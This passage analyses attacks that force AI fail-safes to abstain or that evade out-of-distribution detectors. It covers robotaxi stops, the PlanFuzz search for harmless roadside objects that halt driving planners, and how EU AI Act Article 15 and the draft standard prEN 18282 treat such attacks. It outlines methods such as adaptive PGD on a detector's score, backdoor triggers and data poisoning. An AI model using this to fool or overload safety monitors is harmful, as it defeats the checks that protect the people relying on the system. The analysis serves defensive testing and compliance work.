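Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* reports that Waymo has more than 100 vehicles in Denver. Thirty stops in under three months, or about one every two or three days, would barely change the average number of stops across a fleet that size. Waymo could link the incidents because its cars recorded the same man each time. Linking them would have been much harder if the attacker had left an ordinary-looking object by the road and gone away before the cars arrived.

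### When stopping is the right decision

Most of these stops don't fit the earlier definition of a triggering attack, which makes the system reject an input it should have handled. A car should stop when a person is in front of it or cones box it in. In these cases, the attackers created a real reason to stop and prolonged it, without fooling the car about its surroundings.

A better detector therefore wouldn't have helped the passengers in January 2026. A better way to end the stop might have helped, such as a faster police response or a remote operator who could find a safe way out. Stopping was less clearly right for the cars with cones on their hoods, because the road ahead may have been clear, but driving off with a loose object on the hood could also be dangerous.

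Driverless cars also get stuck without an attacker. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, stalled Waymos blocked streets and the company paused its service, according to the Associated Press article *Lyft and Uber drivers protest Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations* (2026). The power cut affected cars across the city, whereas the activists with cones had to find and stop them one at a time.

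### A search for harmless objects that stop a car

*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) looked for situations in which a car stops when it should have kept driving. It studied the *behavioural planner*, the part of the software that decides whether to continue, stop or change lanes. The attacker could add only ordinary objects placed within the rules of the road, such as a cardboard box beside the lane or a parked bicycle. The study excluded obstacles directly in the car's path, because the car should stop for those.

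Their program, PlanFuzz, searches as follows:

1. It starts from a simulated drive in which the car correctly keeps going.
2. It adds random objects, and moves any that would obstruct the car to the nearest position where they would not.
3. It runs the planner and measures how close the planner's calculations came to a decision to stop.
4. It keeps the arrangements that came closest, varies and recombines them, and repeats until the planner stops the car or the search no longer improves.

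The third step serves the same purpose as the gradient in PGD. A rule-based planner may answer "continue" for thousands of arrangements, so its answer alone can't guide the search. The distance to the other answer shows which arrangements are worth developing.

One flaw in Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, shows how this works. Apollo calculated the free width of the lane after keeping 0.4 metres clear of every stationary object. If the free width was less than 2.11 metres, the default width of the car, it treated the lane as blocked. A narrow city lane is 2.7 metres wide. With an object just outside each edge, the calculation gives

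2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres

and the car stops, although nothing is in its lane. With an object on only one side, the free width is 2.3 metres and the car continues. But the search records that this arrangement came closer to a stop than an empty roadside, and builds on it. The free width plays the same role as the detector score S(x), and 2.11 metres the same role as the threshold τ, although the planner is checking for space rather than for novelty.

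PlanFuzz found nine flaws, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware, another open-source system. Seven of the nine could make the car stop permanently, one could keep it from ever changing lanes, and one could cause an emergency stop. At a junction with stop signs, for example, Apollo treated bicycles parked off the road as road users that had arrived first, and waited for them to go. PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find each flaw, compared with 208 seconds without the distance measure. A standard software-testing tool found none of the nine in 24 hours.

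Wan and colleagues then tested three of the flaws in simulations of the complete driving system. In one, Autoware stopped about ten metres before two boxes beside an empty lane and was still there half an hour later. They also drove a real car past a cardboard box and a rubbish bin in a car park and fed the recorded sensor data to Autoware, which decided to stop in every frame. Because a person was driving, the test shows that the planner makes this mistake with real sensor data, but not how a car driving itself would behave in traffic.

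Only one of the nine flaws looked like a programming error. The other eight came from cautious settings, which are hard to fix because a smaller safety margin could cause collisions. *Too Afraid to Drive* suggests adjusting the margin to the car's speed, since a slow car needs less room. That could reduce unnecessary stops while keeping the margin at high speed, but the researchers didn't build or test it.

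### How far the study applies today

The study is almost five years old, and it covers old versions of two open-source systems. According to the NPR story on KQED's site, Ziwen Wan, the first author, used open-source data, so his findings are not based specifically on Waymo or Cruise. The planners he tested followed written rules, and Wan and colleagues described learned planners as experimental at the time. Current robotaxis may not have the same flaws.

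Later simulations have produced similar stops in other ways. *SimADFuzz* (2024), a testing tool that looks for many kinds of driving error, found 35 distinct violations, and in 11 of them the car got stuck. In one, the car failed to change lanes around a pedestrian who had stood still for too long. *FuzzSense* (2025) altered the data from Autoware's laser scanner instead of adding objects to the scene. When the false points lay close ahead on the planned route, the car stopped completely and could not find a way around them. To do this, an attacker would need to interfere with the sensor, which is much harder than leaving a box at the roadside.

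### Why the visible cases are a poor sample

The road incidents are good evidence that outsiders have reasons to force a stop and can do it with few resources. The reasons included a political campaign, anger at the technology and possibly commercial rivalry. Wan and colleagues had already suggested in 2022 that a company might attack a competitor's cars to gain an advantage.

But we can't infer from these incidents how often anyone attacks a detector. The activists wanted publicity and filmed themselves, and the man in Denver acted in front of the cars' cameras. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would cause a stop that looked like any other. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo that got stuck near traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. It called remote operators twice, but their help made matters worse, and a road crew eventually had to come. No attacker is known to have been involved,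 but a bystander could not have told whether there was one.

Successful evasion would be even harder to find. If a detector classifies an altered object as familiar, the car continues, and nobody has a reason to investigate unless something goes wrong. Even after a crash, the record might look like an ordinary recognition error. *Beyond Crash* (2026) studies a related attack in which a hostile vehicle gradually influences a camera-based car into taking a different route. The hostile vehicle drives realistically throughout, so other road users would notice little unusual.

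Operators could narrow this gap by keeping the sensor data from every stop and recording which component triggered the stop and what score it had computed. They would also need to use a different detector to rescore a sample of the inputs that the first one accepted, because a log of stops doesn't include successful evasions. An attack that transfers between detectors could still evade both.

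## What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to protect those systems against manipulation by outsiders. The wording clearly covers evasion. It probably covers triggering too, but through a general phrase, because the article's list of attacks fits triggering less well.

The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, counts a system as *high-risk* if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product that needs an outside assessment before sale, as many medical devices do. A system also counts as high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or keeping a water supply running safely. Many systems with detectors fall outside both groups. For example, Annex III's entry on credit assessment excludes systems used to detect financial fraud.

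Article 15 binds a system's *provider*, which develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system in its work. If a hospital buys software that reads X-rays, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

### A fail-safe becomes a target

In the text published by the Council of the EU, Article 15(4) covers errors and faults, and Article 15(5) covers deliberate attacks.

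Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". Recital 75, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts the system when it meets certain anomalies or operates outside set boundaries. An out-of-distribution detector that triggers a safe stop fits this description closely, with the threshold τ as the boundary.

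Article 15(5) requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit the system's vulnerabilities "to alter their use, outputs or performance". A provider who adds a fail-safe to satisfy Article 15(4) gives attackers a new target that Article 15(5) also covers. An attacker who could already make the X-ray software give a wrong answer could also stop it from answering by triggering its detector. The monitor in *ConfGuard* shows how strongly the two duties can conflict, since it stopped most single-window evasion but was easy to trigger.

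Neither Article 15(4) nor Article 15(5) takes priority over the other, and serving a safety purpose doesn't exempt a fail-safe from Article 15(5). The provider could leave the detector out, since Article 15(4) only says that redundancy "may" be used. Attackers would then have no detector to trigger, but the system would act on every novel input, which is hard to reconcile with Article 15(4)'s requirement that it be "as resilient as possible".

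Article 15(4) calls for "technical and organisational measures", while Article 15(5) refers only to "technical solutions". Hiring enough reviewers to cope with a triggering attack is an organisational measure, so it fits more naturally under Article 15(4).

Article 15(4) also requires providers of systems that keep learning after they go on sale to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A detector that updates itself from the inputs it has accepted contains a feedback loop of this kind, and an attacker can exploit it to shift the detector gradually. The rule covers a detector shifted this way if "biased" means any systematic error, but often won't if the word means only unfair treatment of people.

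### Evasion fits the list of attacks

Article 15(5) also lists attacks on weaknesses specific to AI. Where appropriate, the provider's technical solutions must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" them. The list covers

- manipulated training data (data poisoning),
- manipulated pre-trained components (model poisoning),
- "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act also calls adversarial examples or model evasion,
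- attacks on confidentiality, and
- model flaws.

An altered mailbox that passes the detector and gets the label "stop sign" is an input designed to cause a mistake, even if the classifier would have mislabelled the unaltered mailbox too. If the detector uses softmax or energy scores, which are computed from the classifier's own logits, the attack makes the classifier wrongly confident. If the detector is a separate trained model, such as ProoD's discriminator, then that model has made a mistake. The general duty in Article 15(5) covers the attack in any case, because the attacker has altered the system's output.

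Article 15 sets no limit on the size of the alteration. A provider can't rely on a test with pixel changes of at most 1/255 and ignore stickers if attackers could realistically use them against the product.

The list fits less well when the attacker picks an unaltered novel object that the detector happens to accept, because it is debatable whether anyone "designed" that input. The provider would still have to address the weakness under Article 15(4), which applies to errors whether or not anyone intended them.

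### Is a needless abstention a "mistake"?

Triggering raises two questions about the same phrase: whether a needless abstention is a "mistake", and whether "the AI model" made it.

On a narrow reading, the answer to both is no. Abstaining is the cautious response the provider designed, and the classifier's label may still be correct, as it was throughout Galil and El-Yaniv's attack. If the detector is a separate component, the model that does the system's main job has not failed. The Act does not define "AI model" on its own, so its definitions do not extend the term to a detector.

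On a broad reading of Article 15, an attacker who makes the detector misjudge whether an input is familiar has caused a model to make a mistake. If the detector's score is computed from the classifier's logits, the detector is not a separate component from the classifier. If the detector is a trained network, it is itself a model in the ordinary sense.

A recent amendment supports the broad reading for some products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, redefined a "safety component" to include a component of an AI system whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. Many out-of-distribution detectors fit that description, so a trained detector in a medical device could count as a high-risk AI system in its own right if it meets the other conditions. The detector's model would then be "the AI model",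 and rejecting an input needlessly would count as a mistake by that model.

Even if the narrow reading is right about the list, the general duty in Article 15(5) probably covers triggering. It protects three things:

- **Outputs.** The definition of an AI system, as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 3 Definitions*, gives predictions, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs. An attacker who replaces a prediction with a referral to a human has changed the output.
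- **Performance.** Article 3 defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. X-ray software that refers nearly every scan to a radiologist isn't achieving much of its purpose.
- **Use.** A deployer who bought a system to handle routine cases, and now has to handle them by hand, can no longer use it as intended.

The provider's best reply is that abstaining doesn't count as a loss of performance. The provider defines the intended purpose and could describe it as "reading clear scans and referring the rest", which would make every abstention part of the purpose. This reply might excuse a few unnecessary referrals, but not a system that refers clear scans because an outsider altered them.

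In the main legal commentary, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read the list of attacks as non-exhaustive and regard denial-of-service attacks as covered. Triggering a detector resembles denial of service, since both deprive people of a working system. Nolte and colleagues also distinguish vulnerabilities specific to AI from those of the system in general, and the system from the model. The last distinction matters here because the general duty protects the system. An earlier report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (Junklewitz, Hamon and colleagues, 2023), similarly concluded that the draft Act's cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole and not directly to its parts.

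The broad reading is the better one, but no court has tested it because Article 15 does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which could settle the question in practice, although only the courts can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

If triggering is on the list, the provider must consider measures at every stage, from preventing an attack to resolving it. Otherwise only the general duty applies, and the provider must still make the system resilient but has more freedom in how. A provider who reads the list narrowly and tests only the listed attacks might never measure the false-trigger rate.

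The list covers one form of triggering under either reading. The backdoor attack by Lorenz and colleagues relied on data poisoning, which the Act lists regardless of whether the result is a wrong label or an abstention. If a dishonest supplier delivers a model with a hidden trigger, that probably counts as model poisoning.

### Who counts as an attacker

The general duty applies only to "unauthorised third parties", and only when they exploit a vulnerability. Both conditions exclude some harmful abstentions.

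A lender that makes its own model uncertain about certain applicants, as in *Confidential Guardian*, is not a third party, so Article 15(5) doesn't forbid this, though other rules may. It is harder to say whether an applicant who alters a document to fool the lender's system is an unauthorised third party. The lender gave the applicant permission to submit an application, but not to manipulate the system. If permission to submit an input were enough to make someone authorised, Article 15(5) would not cover most of the people who could carry out either attack.

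Fooling a system meets the vulnerability condition, but giving it a real reason to stop does not. Someone who blocks a hospital delivery robot by standing in its way exploits no flaw in its detector, because the robot should stop. Most of the road incidents were of this kind.

A flood of genuinely novel inputs falls in between. The detector correctly rejects each one, but the reviewers receive more cases than they can handle. The vulnerability, if there is one, is the limited capacity of the fallback. Ordinary denial-of-service attacks often work this way, by sending more valid requests than a server can process. If Article 15(5) covers those attacks, it probably also covers a flood of novel inputs.

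### What "appropriate" allows

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, and technical solutions appropriate to "the relevant circumstances and the risks". It does not require a detector to be impossible to fool, and it sets no maximum evasion rate, false-trigger rate or perturbation budget. Nolte and colleagues discuss "appropriate" as one of the terms that need interpretation.

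Article 8 also requires providers to take account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. For detectors, the state of the art is poor, since no defence in the earlier experiments reliably stopped both attacks. A provider could argue that nobody can be expected to do better, but a regulator could reply that such an unreliable detector shouldn't be the only safeguard in a high-risk system. Junklewitz and colleagues likewise acknowledged the limits of methods for securing AI models and looked to protection elsewhere in the system. For a detector, that could mean controlling who can submit inputs, limiting repeated attempts or checking results against a second sensor.

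What is appropriate also depends on what happens after the software abstains. Suppose two hospitals use the same X-ray software. In one, a radiologist reads every scan the same day and uses the software for a second opinion. In the other, the software flags urgent scans overnight, when one doctor covers the whole hospital. A false-trigger rate that causes little harm in the first hospital could delay urgent treatment in the second. A provider who sells to both has to design for both uses or state clearly that the software is unsuitable for one of them.

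The phrase "where appropriate" gives the provider further discretion, but only over the specific measures against the listed attacks. It does not qualify the opening requirement that high-risk systems "shall be resilient". A provider may decide that adversarial training isn't worthwhile for a particular product, but would still need another way to make the product resilient.

Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". It does not mention cybersecurity. A benchmark for false triggers would fall under the last phrase, but no one is required to create one.

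### The duties around Article 15

Article 9 requires providers to run a risk management system that identifies known and reasonably foreseeable risks and takes measures against them. Given the experiments described earlier, a provider who installs an out-of-distribution detector would struggle to argue that forced abstention was unforeseeable. Article 9 also requires providers to consider how the Act's requirements interact, which is the closest the Act comes to addressing the conflict between a fail-safe and its misuse. A provider who tightens the threshold to catch more novel inputs should therefore also record how many additional familiar inputs an attacker could push below it.

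The same article requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The evasion rate and the false-trigger rate at a fixed threshold τ fit this description better than AUROC does.

Article 13 requires the provider's instructions for use to tell the deployer the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider has tested the system, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. A provider who knows that small changes to an input can force the system to abstain should therefore disclose this. The instructions must also describe the computing resources the system needs and the measures for human oversight. They don't have to state how many reviewers the deployer would need during an attack, although the deployer would find it hard to plan for one without that number.

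Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. They must be able to detect anomalies, disregard the system's output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". A provider therefore can't protect the system against forced shutdowns by removing every means of stopping it. Triggering the detector also undermines oversight by taking up the time of the people assigned to watch for problems.

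Article 12 requires automatic logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system after sale. It specifies detailed minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so most providers can decide whether to record abstentions and detector scores, though they would be wise to record both. Without the scores, an investigator could not tell whether familiar inputs had begun to cluster just below the threshold.

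Many providers will buy their detector from another company. Article 25, as revised by the AI Omnibus, requires the provider and the supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A provider could use this requirement to insist on testing the detector with an adaptive attack. But the rule exempts suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A provider who downloads such a detector has to test it without the supplier's help, and remains responsible for the whole system.

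### When a forced shutdown is reportable

Providers must report *serious incidents* to the authorities under Article 73. Article 3 defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to

- death or serious harm to a person's health,
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or
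- serious harm to property or the environment.

The duty depends on the harm caused, whether or not there was an attack. A forced shutdown that only wastes time and money is therefore not a serious incident, even if the attacker repeats it for weeks. The extra labour that *ConfGuard* estimated would not make it one.

Suppose an attacker triggers a safe shutdown of a waterworks' control system, and the water supply is off for three hours. The disruption is serious but not irreversible, so it doesn't meet the infrastructure test. The incident would be reportable on another ground if, for example, a hospital patient suffered serious harm because of the lost supply.

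A provider must report a serious incident even if its system led to the harm only indirectly. For example, Annex III includes systems that classify emergency calls. Suppose an attacker adds noise to the phone line, and the detector rejects the calls as unfamiliar and sends them to a queue for human operators. If a caller dies while waiting, the provider can't avoid reporting by arguing that the system gave no wrong answer. It must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than ten days after learning of the death. The usual limit is 15 days, or two days for critical infrastructure.

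The definition includes any "incident" as well as a "malfunction", so it matters less whether a shutdown that follows the design is a malfunction. Evidence is the harder problem, because a provider may not realize that the detector caused a delay.

For medical devices, the Act limits reporting under Article 73 to breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own rules for reporting harm to patients. If an attacker forced X-ray software to abstain and this delayed a diagnosis, the manufacturer would have to check those rules for any duty to report.

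### How the Cyber Resilience Act can stand in

Some providers can satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through another law. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets "essential cybersecurity requirements" for products with digital elements (reproduced in *The Cyber Resilience Act*, cyberresilienceact.eu). Under its Article 12, a high-risk AI system that meets these requirements counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council copied this rule into the AI Act in 2026 as Article 42(3) to make it more visible.

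The rule applies only to the extent that the requirements are covered by the product's EU declaration of conformity, the manufacturer's formal statement that the product complies. It also doesn't cover robustness, so the provider still has to show that the fail-safe satisfies Article 15(4).

This route may cover triggering attacks more clearly than Article 15(5) does. The Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements include protecting the availability of a product's essential functions, with measures against denial-of-service attacks, whether or not a model made a "mistake". But an assessor might test the product only against a flood of network traffic and never try an altered image. Recital 77 of the AI Act addresses this by stating that the risk assessment should consider weaknesses specific to AI, including adversarial attacks.

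The Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Manufacturers might therefore have to report a forced shutdown that is not a serious incident under the AI Act.

Medical devices and type-approved road vehicles are outside the Cyber Resilience Act, so their manufacturers can't use this route.

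### Why most cars fall outside Article 15

Article 15 does not apply directly to robotaxis, which provide the most visible examples of outsiders forcing a machine to stop. A new type of car needs approval under type-approval law before it can be sold in the EU, and the AI Act lists that law in Section B of Annex I. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, and Articles 8 to 15 are not among them.

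Instead, the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under type-approval law. Under the AI Omnibus, the sectoral laws are expected to include corresponding requirements "in due course", but no date is given. Type-approval law already requires carmakers to meet the cybersecurity rules in UN Regulation No 155. Member States may allow road tests that check such products against Articles 8 to 15, so a manufacturer could test a car against Article 15 before any equivalent rule becomes binding.

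The AI Omnibus moved machinery to Section B as well. An industrial maintenance monitor would therefore fall outside Article 15 if it is high-risk only because it is a safety component of a machine. The Commission must add requirements to machinery law that reflect the AI Act's, and they must apply by 2 August 2028, whereas the type-approval rules have no deadline. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act, which could include prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard.

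A monitor sold only to improve efficiency may not be high-risk. The new definition excludes AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A monitor that signals when to replace a worn factory part might qualify for the exclusion if a breakdown only stops production, but not if it could injure workers.

### When the duties begin

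The AI Omnibus also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2026. According to the Official Journal, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

| System | What applies | From |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as credit assessment or recruitment | Article 15 | 2 December 2027 |
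| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Article 15, unless the Commission limits it | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Equivalent requirements under machinery law | 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Type-approved road vehicles | Future requirements under type-approval law | No date set |

The Commission may limit Article 15 for a Section A product if the law on that product already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those limits apply, so a provider of X-ray software can't yet be sure how much of Article 15 will apply.

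Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Further units of the same type and model share the exemption. If public authorities are meant to use the system, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if its design hasn't changed.

This exemption could discourage providers from improving older detectors, because retraining a model on attacked images, as ALOE does, might count as a significant change and bring the whole system under the Act. A provider planning such an upgrade has a reason to finish it before the deadline.

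The EU cited late technical standards as one of its main reasons for the delay. Providers need these standards because Article 15 requires their systems to be resilient but doesn't specify which attacks to test or what result is good enough.

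## The draft European standard and the tests it calls for

A harmonised standard is a technical document that the European Commission requests to show companies how to meet an EU law. The AI Act does not have one for cybersecurity yet. The candidate is prEN 18282, a draft that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent out for comment in May 2026. Its definitions fit attacks that trigger a detector better than the list of attacks in the Act's Article 15 does, but none of its headings mentions abstentions or fallbacks.

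### What a provider gains by following a standard

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards, as a document in a European Ombudsman inquiry explains. The European Commission requests a standard, the standards bodies write it, and the Commission can cite it in the EU's Official Journal if it finds that the standard meets the request. For the AI Act, the Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including separate ones for robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight. Each cited standard will have an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements.

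Once the standard is cited, a provider who follows it has a *presumption of conformity*. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) explains that the regulator then treats the product as lawful unless someone shows otherwise. A regulator could still find that a certified system breaches Article 15 if a researcher showed that a low-effort attack could make it abstain on nearly everything.

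The presumption of conformity also covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. The first standard cited for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, concerns quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that this standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 alone. A provider can follow it fully without testing its own detector against attacks.

### Where the draft stands

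CEN-CENELEC's draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), entered public enquiry on 7 May 2026. Germany's edition, DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), was open for comments until 15 July. Standards catalogues still list the document as a draft, with publication planned for 12 January 2027, and do not give the enquiry's result. The cover carries a warning that the text may change and is not a European Standard.

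The free sample contains the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and about half of the definitions. It includes the headings of the requirement clauses but not their wording, so readers can't tell from it what a provider would have to do. DIN sells the full draft from €149.80.

Comments from the enquiry may not affect the first edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure for urgent AI standards. If the enquiry goes well, the two bodies skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version. If they do this with prEN 18282, a reviewer who asked for a test of forced abstentions might have to wait for the second edition. Outsiders have also complained that the drafting is hard to follow, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency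 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to act.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the EU set fixed deadlines for the Act and did not link them to the publication of standards. CEN and CENELEC had published EN 18286 by 30 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert dates its citation to 14 October, more than ten weeks later. At the same pace, a cybersecurity standard published in January 2027 could be cited by spring, well before Article 15 starts to apply in December. If the schedule slips, providers will have to show compliance without the presumption of conformity.

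### How the definitions fit the two attacks

The draft supports Article 15(5), and its scope repeats the Act's list of attacks almost word for word. Its definitions go further and help with the two doubts about triggering, which are whether a needless abstention is a "mistake" and whether "the AI model" made it.

The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, compared to "a typical or expected input", that results in "significantly different and unwanted behaviour of the AI system". A slightly altered stop sign that makes a car switch to its fallback fits this definition well. Even if the classifier still labels the sign correctly, the car's behaviour is different and unwanted, and the definition is about the behaviour of the system rather than the model.

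Evasion fits less well. A mailbox is not a typical or expected input for a traffic-sign classifier, so a slightly altered mailbox is not obviously a small change to a typical or expected input. A sticker or a custom-made sign is also hard to call a small perturbation.

A second definition, *model evasion*, covers these cases. It describes an attack that can "alter correct behaviour of an AI system on specific input or classes of inputs", with no limit on the size of the change. The detector was correct to reject the mailbox and to accept the stop sign before the attacker altered those decisions, so the definition covers both evasion and triggering. It doesn't cover an attacker who picks an unaltered novel object that the detector already accepts, because accepting it was never correct.

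The draft also defines "AI model", a term the Act does not define on its own. The definition includes any computational model that generates outputs such as classifications or decisions from input data, whether or not the model was produced by machine learning. A separate detector that decides between "accept" and "reject" would qualify, even if it only measures a distance and compares it with a threshold. This supports the broad reading of Article 15, although a definition in a standard can't bind a court interpreting the Act.

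Three more definitions matter for triggering:

- A *cybersecurity incident* is an event that compromises, or could compromise, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system. No one has to suffer harm, unlike with a serious incident under the Act. But availability means being "accessible and usable on demand", and a system that abstains once is still usable. A single forced abstention is therefore an incident only because of what it could lead to, while thousands of them clearly qualify.
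- A *cybersecurity risk* is a potential for "loss or disruption", which would include the reviewers' extra hours and the delays.
- *Data poisoning* includes poisoning data that the system uses while it is running. An attacker who gradually shifts a self-updating detector, or the history in *ConfGuard*'s maintenance monitor, fits this description.

The draft's scope also improves on the Act's wording by covering "organizational and technical solutions", where Article 15(5) refers to "technical solutions". The draft's definition of a control includes organisational measures that support continued operation, so a provider could count extra reviewers as a cybersecurity measure. The draft is less clear about who should plan for the extra reviewers. According to its introduction, it doesn't replace requirements on human oversight, and a fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists human oversight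 as the subject of a separate draft. Unless the working groups coordinate, one standard could cover attacks on the detector and another the reviewers, without either covering an attack that overloads the reviewers by triggering the detector.

### Room for alternatives

The draft's introduction sets out four principles. One is that no provider can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, so the measures are meant to provide an appropriate level of resilience. Another lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique isn't "reasonably attainable", if the technical documentation justifies them.

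Both principles suit out-of-distribution detectors because the known defences are so limited. But "not reasonably attainable" could become an excuse for not testing. Measuring how often an attack succeeds is much easier than preventing it, so a justification without that measurement deserves little weight.

### How other documents divide the attacks

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning is final, but it defines terms and does not set requirements that a product can pass or fail. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, so triggering a detector counts as an availability breakdown, whatever the method. The draft standard's clauses on measures have no separate heading for availability because they follow the Act and group attacks mainly by method.

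ISO/IEC 27090, international guidance on security threats to AI systems, was still a draft when CEN and CENELEC circulated prEN 18282 in May 2026. The European draft adapts its definitions of data poisoning and model theft from ISO/IEC 27090 and takes its definition of availability from an older information-security vocabulary. It gives no source for its definition of model evasion, so the two documents may describe evasion differently.

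ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, has already published EN 304 223. According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026), it sets out 13 principles for securing AI systems from design to end of life and addresses threats including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the system reads. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* gives a similar list. Neither summary mentions evasion or forced abstention. The standard sets a baseline for AI systems in general, and according to techUK, ETSI was still working on a document for assessing conformity with it. A provider could follow the standard today, but doing so would not give a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

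### Five kinds of measure for each attack

Clause 10.3 of the draft covers "adversarial attacks or model evasion" under five headings taken from the Act: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. The table applies those headings to a detector, using measures drawn from the experiments and cases described earlier, not from the draft.

| Heading | Against evasion | Against triggering |
|---|---|---|
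| Prevent | Train on attacked outliers; limit repeated attempts | Train on attacked familiar inputs; protect the sensor data; check training data for planted triggers |
| Detect | Rescore a sample of accepted inputs with a different detector | Set abstention-rate alarms for each device or customer |
| Respond | Send all inputs from a suspected source to review | Treat repeated abstentions from one source as one urgent case |
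| Resolve | Trace and correct earlier decisions on that source's inputs; fix and retest the detector | Remove the cause; clear the backlog; fix and retest the detector |
| Control | Limit what the system can do on the strength of one accepted input | Give the fallback enough capacity; keep one source from using all of it |

The two columns differ most under "detect". A reviewer sees every input that a triggering attack sends to the fallback and can mark it as one the system should have handled. If the share marked this way rises from 20% to 70%, the operator has good evidence of an attack or a fault. Nobody reviews the inputs that an evasion attack gets accepted, so the operator needs extra checks to find them. A provider could make marking almost effortless by adding a "should have been automatic" button to the reviewer's screen.

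Some responses to one attack make the other easier. Loosening the threshold to shorten the review queue helps an attacker evade the detector. Sending a suspicious source's inputs to review helps with triggering, because an attacker could behave suspiciously on purpose to fill the queue. A response plan should therefore state who may change the threshold, for how long, and what extra checks apply in the meantime.

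### What a test would have to specify

The draft has separate headings for identifying relevant attacks, designing and running the test, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. According to its scope, it provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. Those criteria probably don't include detailed pass marks. In the table of contents, "Acceptance criteria" starts on the same page as the next clause, which leaves little room for figures for different products and attacks. If so, providers would set most of the pass marks themselves.

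A provider should test with a white-box attacker even if it keeps the model secret, because attacks can transfer from one model to another. A second test can give the attacker only what an outsider would see and a limited number of attempts. If the outsider succeeds more often than the white-box attacker, the white-box attack was badly designed, because a white-box attacker can do everything an outsider can.

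The evaluator should fix the threshold before the attack, target the detector's own score with an adaptive attack, and report evasion and triggering separately. The test also needs enough inputs. If none of 300 altered inputs gets through, the attack's true success rate could still be about 1%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of trials. The evaluator should report separate results for different kinds of novel input, as GOOD's guarantees for digits showed.

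**Acceptance criteria.** An acceptable evasion rate depends on the harm from a wrong decision. An acceptable false-trigger rate depends on the fallback. Let a₀ again be the normal abstention rate, q the share of inputs that the attacker alters, and c the share of all inputs that the fallback can handle. By the earlier formula for abstentions under attack, the fallback can cope only if the false-trigger rate f satisfies

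f ≤ (c − (1 − q) · a₀) / q

### A sample test record

The record below is an illustration with invented figures, not a requirement of the draft. It concerns software that reads chest X-rays overnight and refers unfamiliar scans to the one doctor on duty. The hospital has ten scanners, each producing 40 scans a night. The attacker controls the files from one scanner.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threshold | τ = 2.0, fixed before the test to accept 95% of clean familiar scans |
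| Perturbation budget | 4/255 per pixel |
| Attacker's knowledge | White-box |
| Adaptive attack | PGD on the detector's own score, 200 steps from each of 20 random starts |
| Evasion rate | 42% (210 of 500 novel scans accepted); 12% without an attack |
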